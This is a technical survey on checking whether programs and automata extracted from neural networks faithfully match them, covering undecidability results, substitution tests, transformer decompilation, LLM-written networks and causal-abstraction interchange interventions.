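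Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, study networks that predict the next symbol. A string's weight is the product of the probabilities the network predicts for its symbols. The networks have one layer of ReLUs and rational parameters, and they calculate with unlimited precision. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such networks, whether both give the same weight to every string.

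The proof uses the halting problem, the fact that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it ever stops. Chen and colleagues build a network that simulates one step of a program with each symbol it reads. Two of its units have equal values until the program stops, when they differ by 1. The only symbol is "a", and until the two units differ, the network gives "a" and the end of the string a probability of one half each. The program therefore never stops if and only if the network matches one that always gives each a probability of one half.

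A one-state automaton can also predict one half every time. Marzouk and de la Higuera use this to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a probabilistic automaton and such a network are equivalent.

The same construction applies to networks that accept or reject strings. Suppose the network accepts while the two units are equal and rejects when they differ, and the extracted automaton has a single state that accepts everything. The automaton then adds behaviour exactly when the program stops, so no checker can always tell whether even this trivial automaton adds behaviour. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as open the closely related question of whether an algorithm can compare an ordinary automaton with the set of strings whose weight reaches some threshold. Chen and colleagues' work seems to show that none can. They construct a network in which some string has a weight of at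 least 0.25 if the program stops, and every string has a weight below 0.12 if it does not. Comparing the set of strings with a weight of at least 0.2 with an automaton that accepts nothing would therefore solve the halting problem.

The results of Marzouk and de la Higuera depend on what they assume about the network:

| Question about a network and a probabilistic automaton | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
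| Do they give every string the same weight? | One layer of ReLUs, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Do they agree on all strings up to length $m$? | One layer of ReLUs, exact arithmetic | Decidable in principle, but EXP-hard |
| Do they differ by more than $c$ on some string? | Weights add up to 1; any computable activation function | Decidable |
| Do they differ by more than $c$ on some string up to a given length? | As above, and also LSTMs, GRUs and finite precision | NP-hard |

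An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time method can solve it. The problem is EXP-hard here because a few digits can specify an enormous $m$.

A simple algorithm works for the decidable case, where the weights of all strings add up to 1 for both the network and the automaton. It compares the two weights of each string, in order of length, and keeps a running total for each model. Once both totals reach $1 - c$, no remaining string can have a weight above $c$ in either model, so the two can't differ by more than $c$ on any of them. The search always ends, but it may take extremely long. It also establishes agreement only to within $c$, and most long strings have weights far smaller than any practical $c$.

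A network running on a computer stores each hidden value in a fixed number of bits, so the undecidable cases do not describe it. With 100 hidden values of 32 bits each, the network has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, which makes it a finite automaton. Testing a finite set of strings could then establish whether an extracted automaton matches it, but some strings might need to be nearly 2³²⁰⁰ symbols long. The check is therefore possible in principle but impractical, and the NP-hardness result applies to such networks too. Jiang and colleagues note that verifying transformers is also undecidable.

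## Programs extracted from transformers and tested by substitution

Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer's input. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), a head computes an $n \times n$ table of weights. Row $i$ contains the weights the head uses for token $i$, one for each token in the text, and they add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted average of information from all the positions.

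GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a program that describes one head covers only a small part of the model. Researchers can test such a program by substitution, which means running the model with the program in place of the head and measuring how much the model's output changes.

### What a substitution can reveal

If the model's output on some input changes, the program must have produced something different from the component it replaced, but the program may still be wrong even if the output stays the same.

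In the network relu(relu(2a + b) − 1), a program that outputs 2a + b when that is above 1 and 0 otherwise can replace the inner ReLU without changing the network's output. When a and b are both 0.25, the inner ReLU outputs 0.75 and the program outputs 0, but the outer ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. The same happens at every input where the program is wrong, so no substitution test on this network could find the error. Compared with the inner ReLU, the program adds behaviour that does not appear in the final outputs.

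Other parts of a model can mask an error in a program by doing the same job as the component it replaced, as the bypass in Somani's larger model does. Errors in two programs can also cancel out when both are installed. A substitution test covers only the inputs someone runs, so it has all the limits of sampled agreement.

### Programs for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict a head's attention table from the text alone. They worked with all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

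1. They recorded each head's attention on short children's stories and summarised the strongest 2.5% of the weights in a prompt.
2. The language model (mainly Claude Sonnet 4) wrote a program, which could use standard tools for grammatical analysis.
3. They scored the program against the real attention tables, showed the language model the best and worst cases, and asked for one revision.
4. For each head, they chose the highest-scoring program from the whole library, including programs written for other heads.

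The last step mattered because the best program for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's was written for a different head.

The score compares the real table $A$ with the predicted table $\hat A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}.$$

The score can be converted into a measure of added attention. Every row of both tables adds up to 1, so if a share $d$ of the program's attention exceeds what the head gives the same positions, the score is $(1-d)/(1+d)$. A score of 70% therefore means that $d$ is about 18%. Hayes and colleagues report average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B in their main text, but 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama in an appendix. At 61%, $d$ is about 24%.

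Some of the programs attend to positions that the original heads largely ignore. In one BERT example, the program makes tokens attend to themselves, a pattern the head does not show. Hayes and colleagues write that their programs "sometimes hallucinate structural features". The prompt may contribute to this, since it summarises the strongest weights and so gives little information about where the head does not attend.

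For the substitution test, they replaced the best-matched heads first. The program supplied only the attention table, and the network's own weights still determined what information the head passed on. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose by as little as 16% on average. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant drop in score. But each score came from only 200 questions, so a score near 50% could be off by seven points by chance.

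A 16% rise in perplexity is also an average, so it could hide large errors. For example, perplexity would rise this much if the predictions stayed the same on 95% of tokens and the correct token became about 19 times less likely on the other 5%.

Two comparisons show what the test can detect. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced, so the test detects programs that send attention to badly wrong places. When they removed the heads instead, perplexity rose much less. In TinyLlama, removing up to about a quarter of the heads had the same effect on perplexity as replacing them with programs. On the benchmarks, removal and replacement gave nearly indistinguishable results until they affected about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's.

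Hayes and colleagues suggest that many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token and contribute almost nothing to the output. For such a head, a good program gives the same result as no program, so the benchmark scores are weak evidence that the programs are right. The comparison also suggests that added attention can do more harm than missing attention, because a wrong program brings in information that an idle head would not.

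### Decompiling a whole transformer

When a program replaces every component of a network, no original component remains to mask the program's errors. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract such programs from small transformers, each trained in the ordinary way on one artificial task, such as sorting numbers or copying a string.

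Extraction begins with an exact translation of the network into a program. Transformers rescale their numbers between layers, and if a fixed linear operation can replace this rescaling, the whole network has an equivalent program in a language called D-RASP. The program's variables hold readable information, such as which tokens occur at which positions. It needs a variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program for a one-layer network had 56 lines and the program for a four-layer network had 16,201,616.

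Huang and colleagues then cut every part whose removal barely changes the output, and replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations such as "attend where the two tokens are equal". Both programs for finding the most frequent character shrank to three lines, which count how often each character appears and output the most common one.

The shortened programs are no longer exact. Huang and colleagues test them on random inputs of up to 150 tokens and count an input as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position. They report the shortest program that matches on at least 90% of inputs. A reported program may therefore add behaviour on up to a tenth of the tested inputs, and choosing the shortest favours programs close to that limit.

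For eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages, some network trained on short inputs also handled longer ones. The method worked on all eight of these tasks and 9 of these languages. It failed on every network that did not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues take these failures as a sign that the networks contain no short program. That seems plausible, but they acknowledge that the method could miss a short program, for instance when the rescaling cannot be made linear.

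### Transformers built for extraction

Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by constraining the network before training. Their Discrete Transformer has four kinds of part:

- The memory at each position is a list of single numbers. Each module appends its result to the list, so no module overwrites another's.
- An attention head picks one position and copies one number from it.
- An arithmetic module usually takes two numbers from the list and returns one.
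- The output is a weighted sum of the numbers on the list.

Early in training, each choice of what to read is a blend of several options. A setting called the temperature then falls from 10 to 0.1, which narrows each blend to a single option.

To turn the trained network into Python, Zhang and colleagues check whether each head looks back a fixed number of positions, or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each arithmetic module, they record inputs and outputs and search for a formula that fits them. A head passes if it follows the pattern at a large fraction of positions, so the code may be wrong at the rest. Some heads fit neither pattern, but in the cases Zhang and colleagues traced, nothing later in the network used those heads' output.

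The benchmark has 29 tasks, many taken from the tests of MIPS, the method that extracts Python from recurrent networks. On the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, 20 of the programs gave the right answer on every test example after rounding, compared with 21 for MIPS. MIPS cannot handle the other five, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object. For three of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the network. Once the network had enough parts for the task, they obtained a program from all three random starting points.

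Zhang and colleagues present the programs' low errors as evidence of fidelity to the network. However, the errors seem to be relative to the correct answers. On the four tasks where the programs fell short, their errors nearly equal the networks' own training errors:

| Task | Program's accuracy | Program's error | Networks' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary division by 3 | 67% | 0.469 | 0.469 |
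| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Balanced brackets | 98% | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Binary addition | 99% | 0.149 | 0.158 |
| Bitwise OR | 100% | 0.001 | 0.024 |

The last column is the square root of the training loss, averaged over three networks. The extraction probably didn't cause the failure on division, since the networks had not learned to divide. But equal average errors don't show that the program and the network are wrong on the same inputs. On bitwise OR, the program did much better than the average network. Zhang and colleagues may have extracted it from the best of the three, or the formula may have corrected some of the network's errors, which would be added behaviour.

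An exact formula for the task can also differ from the network outside the declared domain. The code extracted for deciding whether exactly one of two bits is 1 simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. If the arithmetic modules use ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear and cannot compute the product xy exactly over a continuous range, so the formula and the network must disagree on some inputs between 0 and 1.

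Narrowing the blends to single options can itself change the behaviour. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) study Transformer Programs, an earlier design on which the Discrete Transformer builds. Partway through training on addition, one network answered 90.50% of sums correctly while its choices were still blends. The Python program extracted from it then got 14.16% right. The scoring rules differed slightly, but if the test sums were the same, the program contradicted the network on about three quarters of them. Lee and colleagues therefore evaluate the blended network, the network with single choices and the Python program separately.

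A solver also found an error in one program that had passed every sampled test. The program counts how often each value occurs in its input, but it answers "six" when given seven copies of the number 4. It counts to seven correctly, but it can only give answers that were needed in the training data, and seven never was. The network makes the same mistake, so this is not an added behaviour.

Lee and colleagues ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 inputs in the domain and found 42 errors. A random sample of 2,000 of those inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time. They then added examples with larger counts to the training data, and five retrained networks made no errors on the whole domain.

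### Networks that a language model wrote

In November 2026, researchers reported a more direct way to get code from weights: asking a frontier language model for it. The experiments grew out of work by Takehi and colleagues at MIT on what they call weight-space programming, in which a language model itself reads or writes a network's weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, recount that in a single reply and without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a small version of Breakout. The network scored 517. In the replication, three more networks written by Astra scored 514, 550 and 307.

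Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to separately translate one of Astra's Breakout networks into Python. Both models had the network's weights and architecture and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python, but their instructions forbade running the network or simulating the game.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. When substituted for the whole network, they averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games, the same as the network. The two models also gave the same explanation of how the network works. It ignores the bricks. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

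The recovered programs also reproduced bad play. Goworek and colleagues had the same two models decompile Breakout networks produced by three other language models. These networks scored 336, 14 and 1, and the programs matched them in every state tested. This is good evidence against added behaviour, because a program based on how Breakout should be played would have disagreed with the network that scored 1.

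For Astra's network, the rules also matched on impossible board states. Its decision units have such large weights that they are always fully on or off. The network by Opus 5.5 has smaller weights in those units, and rules describe it exactly only for states that can occur in a game.

These networks are unusually easy to decompile because each began as a plan that a language model then encoded in weights. They look very different from a network trained by reinforcement learning:

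| Breakout network | Weights that are not zero | Median size | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) found the same pattern in networks that language models designed for 20 unpublished games. In these networks, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. Decompiling one recovers a program that was deliberately built into it, whereas a trained network may not contain a program.

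### Networks trained in the ordinary way

For trained networks, Goworek and colleagues report only verbal descriptions, not decompiled programs. Astra and Opus 5.5 correctly named the game for all four trained game-playing networks every time, but fell to chance when the weights were shuffled. Much of the information needed to identify the game is in the input layer, which shows where on the board each kind of object appears. A person can see the same layout in a simple heatmap of the weights.

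Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three games not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each three times. Astra recovered the layout in every run. One early network for a Whac-A-Mole game used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

Astra mostly failed to identify how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole with the action that otherwise does nothing. Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and the network as avoiding the hitting action. In a game where the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and called the game Frogger in all three runs. In a third game, Astra correctly described "up" and "down" as firing shots in one run, but described the targets as things to catch in the other two. A program based on these descriptions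 would add behaviour. For example, it would walk onto moles and never hit one on purpose.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that Opus 5.5 invented more when it read image classifiers of about 125,000 weights without tools. It mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs. It named one output "frog", although a feature that favours that output responds most strongly to trees.

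In the most telling test, Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of vehicles and animals. Opus 5.5 still correctly found that four particular outputs belong together. But it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, because it assumed the dataset's usual order. For instance, it took output 2 for "bird" when that output now meant "airplane". It had derived the grouping from the weights but taken the names from its prior knowledge of the dataset. Most of these results come from single runs, and Ahmed did not test whether Opus 5.5 could calculate a network's output for a given image.

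High scores for reading weights are consistent with this. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), the best model averaged 0.928 out of 1 on ten reading tasks. These tasks involve identifying facts such as which environment a network was trained in, and a model can get those right without knowing what the network does on each input.

Of the programs described here, only those of Huang and colleagues come from whole transformers trained in the ordinary way.

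### When the specification comes first

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. A language model receives a specification in plain language, such as the rule for a card number's check digit, and writes a network that follows it. The symbolic description therefore exists before the network, and the remaining task is to prove that the two agree.

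Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved exact agreement for 12 of 15 such networks on every input in a stated domain. One of the 12 first needed a correction because a wrong constant had shifted every weekday by one day. For a thirteenth network, which calculates income tax, they proved a maximum error of $1.90. The other two networks perform tasks with no exact answer to compare with, such as judging motion from random dots.

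The check-digit network can receive any of $10^{16}$ card numbers, far too many to test. But the digits affect its hidden units only through a single total, which can take 145 values. Checking those 145 cases took about a tenth of a second and covers every card number.

The proofs also hold for the arithmetic that the networks use. 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24 binary digits of precision. If the terms in a unit's sum are all multiples of some small step, and their absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$ steps, no rounding occurs, whatever order they are added in. The written networks mostly satisfy this because their weights are small integers or short binary fractions.

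To compare proof with sampling, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights in the networks. The proofs caught all 567 changes that made a network inexact, while random tests on 20,000 inputs missed 42 of them. A proof can also show where agreement ends. The network for shortest paths passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but it is correct only for distances up to 4,096 and gives wrong answers beyond that without warning.

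The same kind of proof might work for a decompiled program if the network's weights are similarly simple, as they are in Astra's Breakout network. Trained networks rarely have such simple weights, and even a correct specification of a trained network's task may describe the network badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same design as their weekday network on dates from 1900 to 2099. In other centuries, the trained networks gave the right weekday for only 6.7% to 15.4% of dates. The calendar rule describes the written network exactly, but it would add behaviour that the trained networks don't have on about 85% to 93% of those dates.

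## Whether the program's internal steps are the network's own

A program can give the network's output on every input but reach it by steps that the network never takes. Take a small network that receives three bits, a, b and c, adds them up to get s, and outputs

$$\text{relu}(s) - 2\,\text{relu}(s-1) + 2\,\text{relu}(s-2).$$

The output is 0, 1, 0 and 1 when s is 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the network computes parity: it outputs 1 when an odd number of bits are on. Two programs match it on all eight inputs:

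- The counting program counts the bits that are on and outputs 1 if the count is odd.
- The pairing program first sets t to 1 if exactly one of a and b is on, and to 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 if exactly one of t and c is 1.

The network's three hidden units depend only on s, so they have the same values on (1, 0, 0) as on (0, 0, 1). But t is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so no method could work out t from the hidden units. The network contains the counting program's step but not the pairing program's first step.

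### Whether an extra step is an added behaviour

If behaviour means input-output pairs, as in the definition of completeness used so far, the pairing program adds none. That definition is enough for replacing or certifying the network. For example, the pairing program makes it easy to prove that switching any single bit changes the answer, and the proof holds for the network because the outputs are the same. Counting internal steps as behaviour would also rule out most readable programs, such as decision trees, which test one condition at a time while a network computes a whole layer at once.

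A program's internal steps matter to someone who wants to explain the network or predict what editing it will do. If an engineer prunes the third hidden unit, relu(s − 2), the output changes only on (1, 1, 1), where it becomes −1. This is easy to understand from the counting program, because the third unit is on only when the count is 3. Nothing in the pairing program corresponds to the edit, and removing either of its steps would make four of the eight answers wrong.

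*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three reasons why people usually want more than a description of one fixed set of outputs. People see only a sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases. They want to predict the effect of further training. And the task is often open-ended, so nobody can list all its inputs in advance. If a program is known to match the network on every input in the declared domain, the first reason no longer applies within that domain, but the other two still do.

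### Mapping network states to logic

To say that a network's internal states match a program's, we need an encoding map, a rule for which network states stand for which symbolic states. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a general definition based on such maps. The symbolic system in this definition is a knowledge base, a set of logical sentences. An interpretation assigns true or false to the basic statements, and is a model of the knowledge base if it makes every sentence in it true.

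The definition works in three stages:

1. The encoding map $i$ assigns a set of interpretations to each state of the network.
2. Only the states that the network settles into count. They form the set $X_{\text{inf}}$, which can include a cycle that the network repeats forever. For a feed-forward network, they are usually its input-output pairs.
3. An aggregation function combines the interpretations of those states into one set, $M_N = \text{Agg}(\{i(x) : x \in X_{\text{inf}}\})$.

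One of their examples has two neurons that are each 0 or 1. Each neuron has a constant of 2, a weight of −1 from itself and a weight of −1.5 from the other, and it switches on if the total is at least 0. From (0, 0) both neurons switch on. From (1, 1) the total is 2 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so both switch off. The two mixed states lead to (1, 1). The network therefore always ends up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the neurons stand for statements A and B, the network represents the two interpretations in which A and B have the same truth value.

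Here each state determines the truth of every relevant statement, so the aggregation function is a union. In another example, two neurons encode which of four objects is meant, and two more encode whether each of two statements about it is true. Each state determines the facts about only one object, so only the intersection of all the sets gives a complete interpretation.

Write $M_L$ for the models of a knowledge base $L$. The network is a *neural model* of $L$ if $M_N$ is not empty and $M_N \subseteq M_L$. It is a *semantic encoding* of $L$ if, in addition, $L$ entails exactly those knowledge bases that are true in every interpretation in $M_N$. For the two-neuron network:

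| Knowledge base | Values of (A, B) it allows | Neural model? | Semantic encoding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have the same value | (0, 0), (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| If A then B | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Yes | No |
| A or not A | All four | Yes | No |
| A and B are both true | (1, 1) | No | No |

A neural model corresponds to soundness in Albarghouthi's sense, because the knowledge base permits everything the network represents but may permit more. Odense and d'Avila Garcez also define a fidelity measure as any score from 0 to 1 that equals 1 exactly when the network is a neural model. A fidelity of 1 in this sense doesn't rule out added behaviour, since even "A or not A", which is true of everything, scores 1.

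### What a semantic encoding still permits

The extra condition removes much of this freedom. The knowledge base "If A then B" fails the condition because A and B always match in the network's settled states, but the knowledge base does not entail that they match. In ordinary propositional logic with a fixed, finite list of statements, each unwanted interpretation can be excluded by some sentence, so the models of a semantic encoding are exactly the network's interpretations.

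In a weaker language, the knowledge base can have further models. Suppose the language has no "not" and its only sentences are "A" and "B". A network settles into the single state (1, 0), and the knowledge base consists of "A". Both make "A" true and neither guarantees "B", so the network is a semantic encoding. But the knowledge base also permits A and B to be true together, which the network never represents. By the definition of completeness, this is an added behaviour. It does not affect any conclusion expressible in this language, but a reader cannot tell from the knowledge base whether B is always false.

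Odense and d'Avila Garcez allow $M_N$ to differ from $M_L$ for a technical reason. In first-order logic, which has statements about "every" and "some", a knowledge base with an infinite model also has models of many larger sizes. There are too many of these models to form a set, and $M_N$ has to be a set. Requiring $M_N = M_L$ would therefore make some knowledge bases impossible to encode in any network.

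A semantic encoding can also leave all of a program's internal steps untested. Odense and d'Avila Garcez divide neurons into visible and hidden, and require the encoding map to give the same result for any two states that differ only in their hidden neurons. If only the parity network's inputs and output are visible, knowledge bases derived from the counting program and the pairing program pass equally well. To test a step, a researcher has to treat the neurons that might carry it out as visible.

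### When any network encodes anything

The definition of a semantic encoding depends on which encoding maps are allowed. Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that it becomes trivial with no restriction. For a network with one stable state, the map can send that state to the set of all models of any consistent knowledge base, such as a tax code or the rules of chess, and send the other states to anything. Then $M_N = M_L$, so the network is a semantic encoding of that knowledge base.

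Philosophers know this problem from debates about whether the mind is a computer. Putnam argued that any physical system can be said to run any automaton if someone labels the system's states the right way. For example, a stone "runs" an automaton that goes from state 1 to state 2 and back if we call its condition at noon and at 12:02 "state 1" and its condition at 12:01 "state 2". Searle made the same point by claiming that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, as *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) recounts. Kolen raised a similar worry about automata extracted from recurrent networks, using an argument about observers of a spinning wheel.

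Even a simple map can be ambiguous. An electronic gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high means true, but OR if high means false.

Researchers have proposed several restrictions on the map:

- *One neuron for each statement.* This is the usual choice for propositional logic, but a network would need infinitely many neurons to represent infinitely many statements.
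- *Distributed statements.* Some neurons specify which statement is meant and others give its truth value, as in the example with four objects.
- *Continuity.* A small change in the network's state must produce a small change in the interpretation.
- *Matching parts.* The network must break down into parts whose causal relations mirror those of the program. Chalmers proposed a condition of this kind in reply to Putnam.
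- *Meaning or use.* The states must carry information about the outside world, or the computation must benefit the system that performs it.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense favour a version of the last idea, in which an encoding is interesting if it affects how well the network can learn its data. They acknowledge that nobody has yet produced general conditions for this. The distributed map largely avoids the problem because the logic's objects are the network's possible inputs, but then it describes what the network does with those inputs and leaves its intermediate steps open.

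### Swapping internal states

Causal abstraction tests the steps directly, by changing them. The substitution test on transformers replaces a component with a program, whereas here the researcher keeps the network whole and moves an internal value from one run to another. Such a swap is called an interchange intervention:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the program on the base, but give one of its steps the value it would have on the source. Record the output.
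3. Run the network on the base, but give the part that is supposed to carry out that step the values it has on the source. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the program's.

The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of tested swaps after which the two outputs agree}}{\text{number of tested swaps}}.$$

Checking the program's internal steps is a fidelity test with a broader definition of input. If each combination of base, source and step counts as an input, a program step that the network does not have can appear as a wrong output.

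The pairing program does so. With (1, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 1) as the source, the swap changes both t and the program's output from 1 to 0. The network's hidden units have the same values on both inputs, so swapping any of them leaves its output at 1. Over all 64 combinations of base and source, no choice of what to swap in the hidden layer makes the program and the network agree on more than 40. The counting program agrees with the network on all 64 if the count corresponds to the three hidden units together.

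The correspondence is also easy to find in a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand. The task, hierarchical equality, is to decide whether two pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. Two hidden units compute relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁). Their outputs are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they represent the step "the first pair matches". When each step has its own block of neurons, the program is called a constructive abstraction of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under swaps alone does not establish where each step is in the network.

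Trained networks rarely have such tidy blocks, because they spread information across many neurons. Before the swap, researchers therefore apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. In distributed alignment search, they train the map to make the network's outputs match the program's. For a network trained on hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues report that they found no direct match with sets of neurons, but that rotating the space of hidden states was enough to reveal one.

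The map can also find steps that are arguably not in the network. One example is a circuit that checks whether inputs 1 and 2 match, works out the final answer from all four inputs, and copies it to the output. It never checks inputs 3 and 4 separately. But its two inner values are equal exactly when inputs 3 and 4 match, so a map can calculate the missing check from them. To set the first check to "match" without changing the calculated one, a researcher has to fix one inner value and also rewire the other to depend only on inputs 3 and 4.

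### What unrestricted maps can match

How far a map can go in supplying missing steps is the subject of a theorem by Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network passes the swap test perfectly for every algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with strings of text.
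- Different inputs always lead to different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. The second, that a hidden state identifies its input, lets the map work out the value that any step of the algorithm would have. The third, that some hidden state leads to each output, lets the map send every swapped combination to a state from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

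The result does not apply to the parity network because that network violates the second assumption. It discards which bits were on, and no map can recover that information. A proposed step can therefore be refuted if it needs information the network has discarded, but this seems to be of little help with language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct.

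Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. Their first experiments used the hierarchical equality task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy for two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the steps are hard to find there. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights. Accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies the first input to an inner variable, stayed near 50% with every map. They attribute this to a map that was too small, because the information seemed to be present in the hidden states.

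The second set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical prompt, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner step, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

| Model | Can it do the task? | Result with non-linear maps |
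|---|---|---|
| Random weights, all sizes | No | Perfect alignment |
| Trained, 31 and 70 million parameters | No | Aligned, with somewhat lower accuracy |
| Trained, 410 million parameters | Yes | Near-perfect alignment |

The random models violate the theorem's last assumption, so the experiment covers a case the proof does not. An untrained model has not learned to track the order of names, so if the swap test detects this step in one, the step must come from the map. A high IIA with a powerful map is therefore very weak evidence that a program's steps belong to the network.

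### Replies to the theorem

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work on new inputs. In one case, Sutter and colleagues found that the learned maps scored poorly when the test prompts used names that had not occurred in training. The maps did generalise to held-out prompts with familiar names, and the researchers do not settle why. Testing on new names, not just new prompts, is therefore an easy way to expose some spurious matches.

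Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this theorem. In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to perfect only after full training. But a linear map assumes that the network stores information linearly, and some networks apparently don't. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store a symbol's position in the size of a number, so that one direction holds several positions. The dilemma in the paper's title is that linear maps may miss real steps while unrestricted maps may find steps that aren't there, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction in between.

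Geiger and colleagues accept that, with an unrestricted map, every such network implements every such algorithm, in the minimal sense that someone with the map can control the network as the algorithm prescribes. But they deny that each of these algorithms explains the network. In their view, a good explanation should predict what the network does on untried inputs, and a map that is foreign to how the network works will not help with this. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which steps located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

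This seems the right way to judge an extracted program's steps, partly because a tester can carry it out. But the verdict then depends on further observations, so no formal relation between the program and the network is enough to decide it.

### When simple maps mislead

Linear maps have a milder form of the same problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that gives plural subjects plural verbs. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The false program to test is "if the subject is a woman, use a plural verb".

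Suppose the neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and the verb's number depends on another direction in the hidden state, where negative values mean singular and positive values mean plural. "The man" and "the woman" both have a value of −0.5 in that direction. A map can use a coordinate that runs diagonally between the two directions. Copying this coordinate's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man moves the state by +1 along both directions. The number value rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb becomes plural, as the false program predicts. The map has connected gender to the verb's number, although the model never used gender to choose the verb.

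Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In a real model with about a billion parameters, a map only slightly richer than a rotation made the subject's gender control the verb's number.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a more plausible program, which adds 27 and 64 as a person would, by carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. They looked for this step in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, and found two dimensions of the hidden state that passed the swap test. In this test, swapping the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. However, erasing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%.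 Erasing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

The geometry also suggested that the carry step was a false match. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but a perpendicular direction shifted the answer by 10. The model really does use a step that matches the verb to a singular or plural subject, and there a single direction could both separate singular from plural subjects and change the verb's form.

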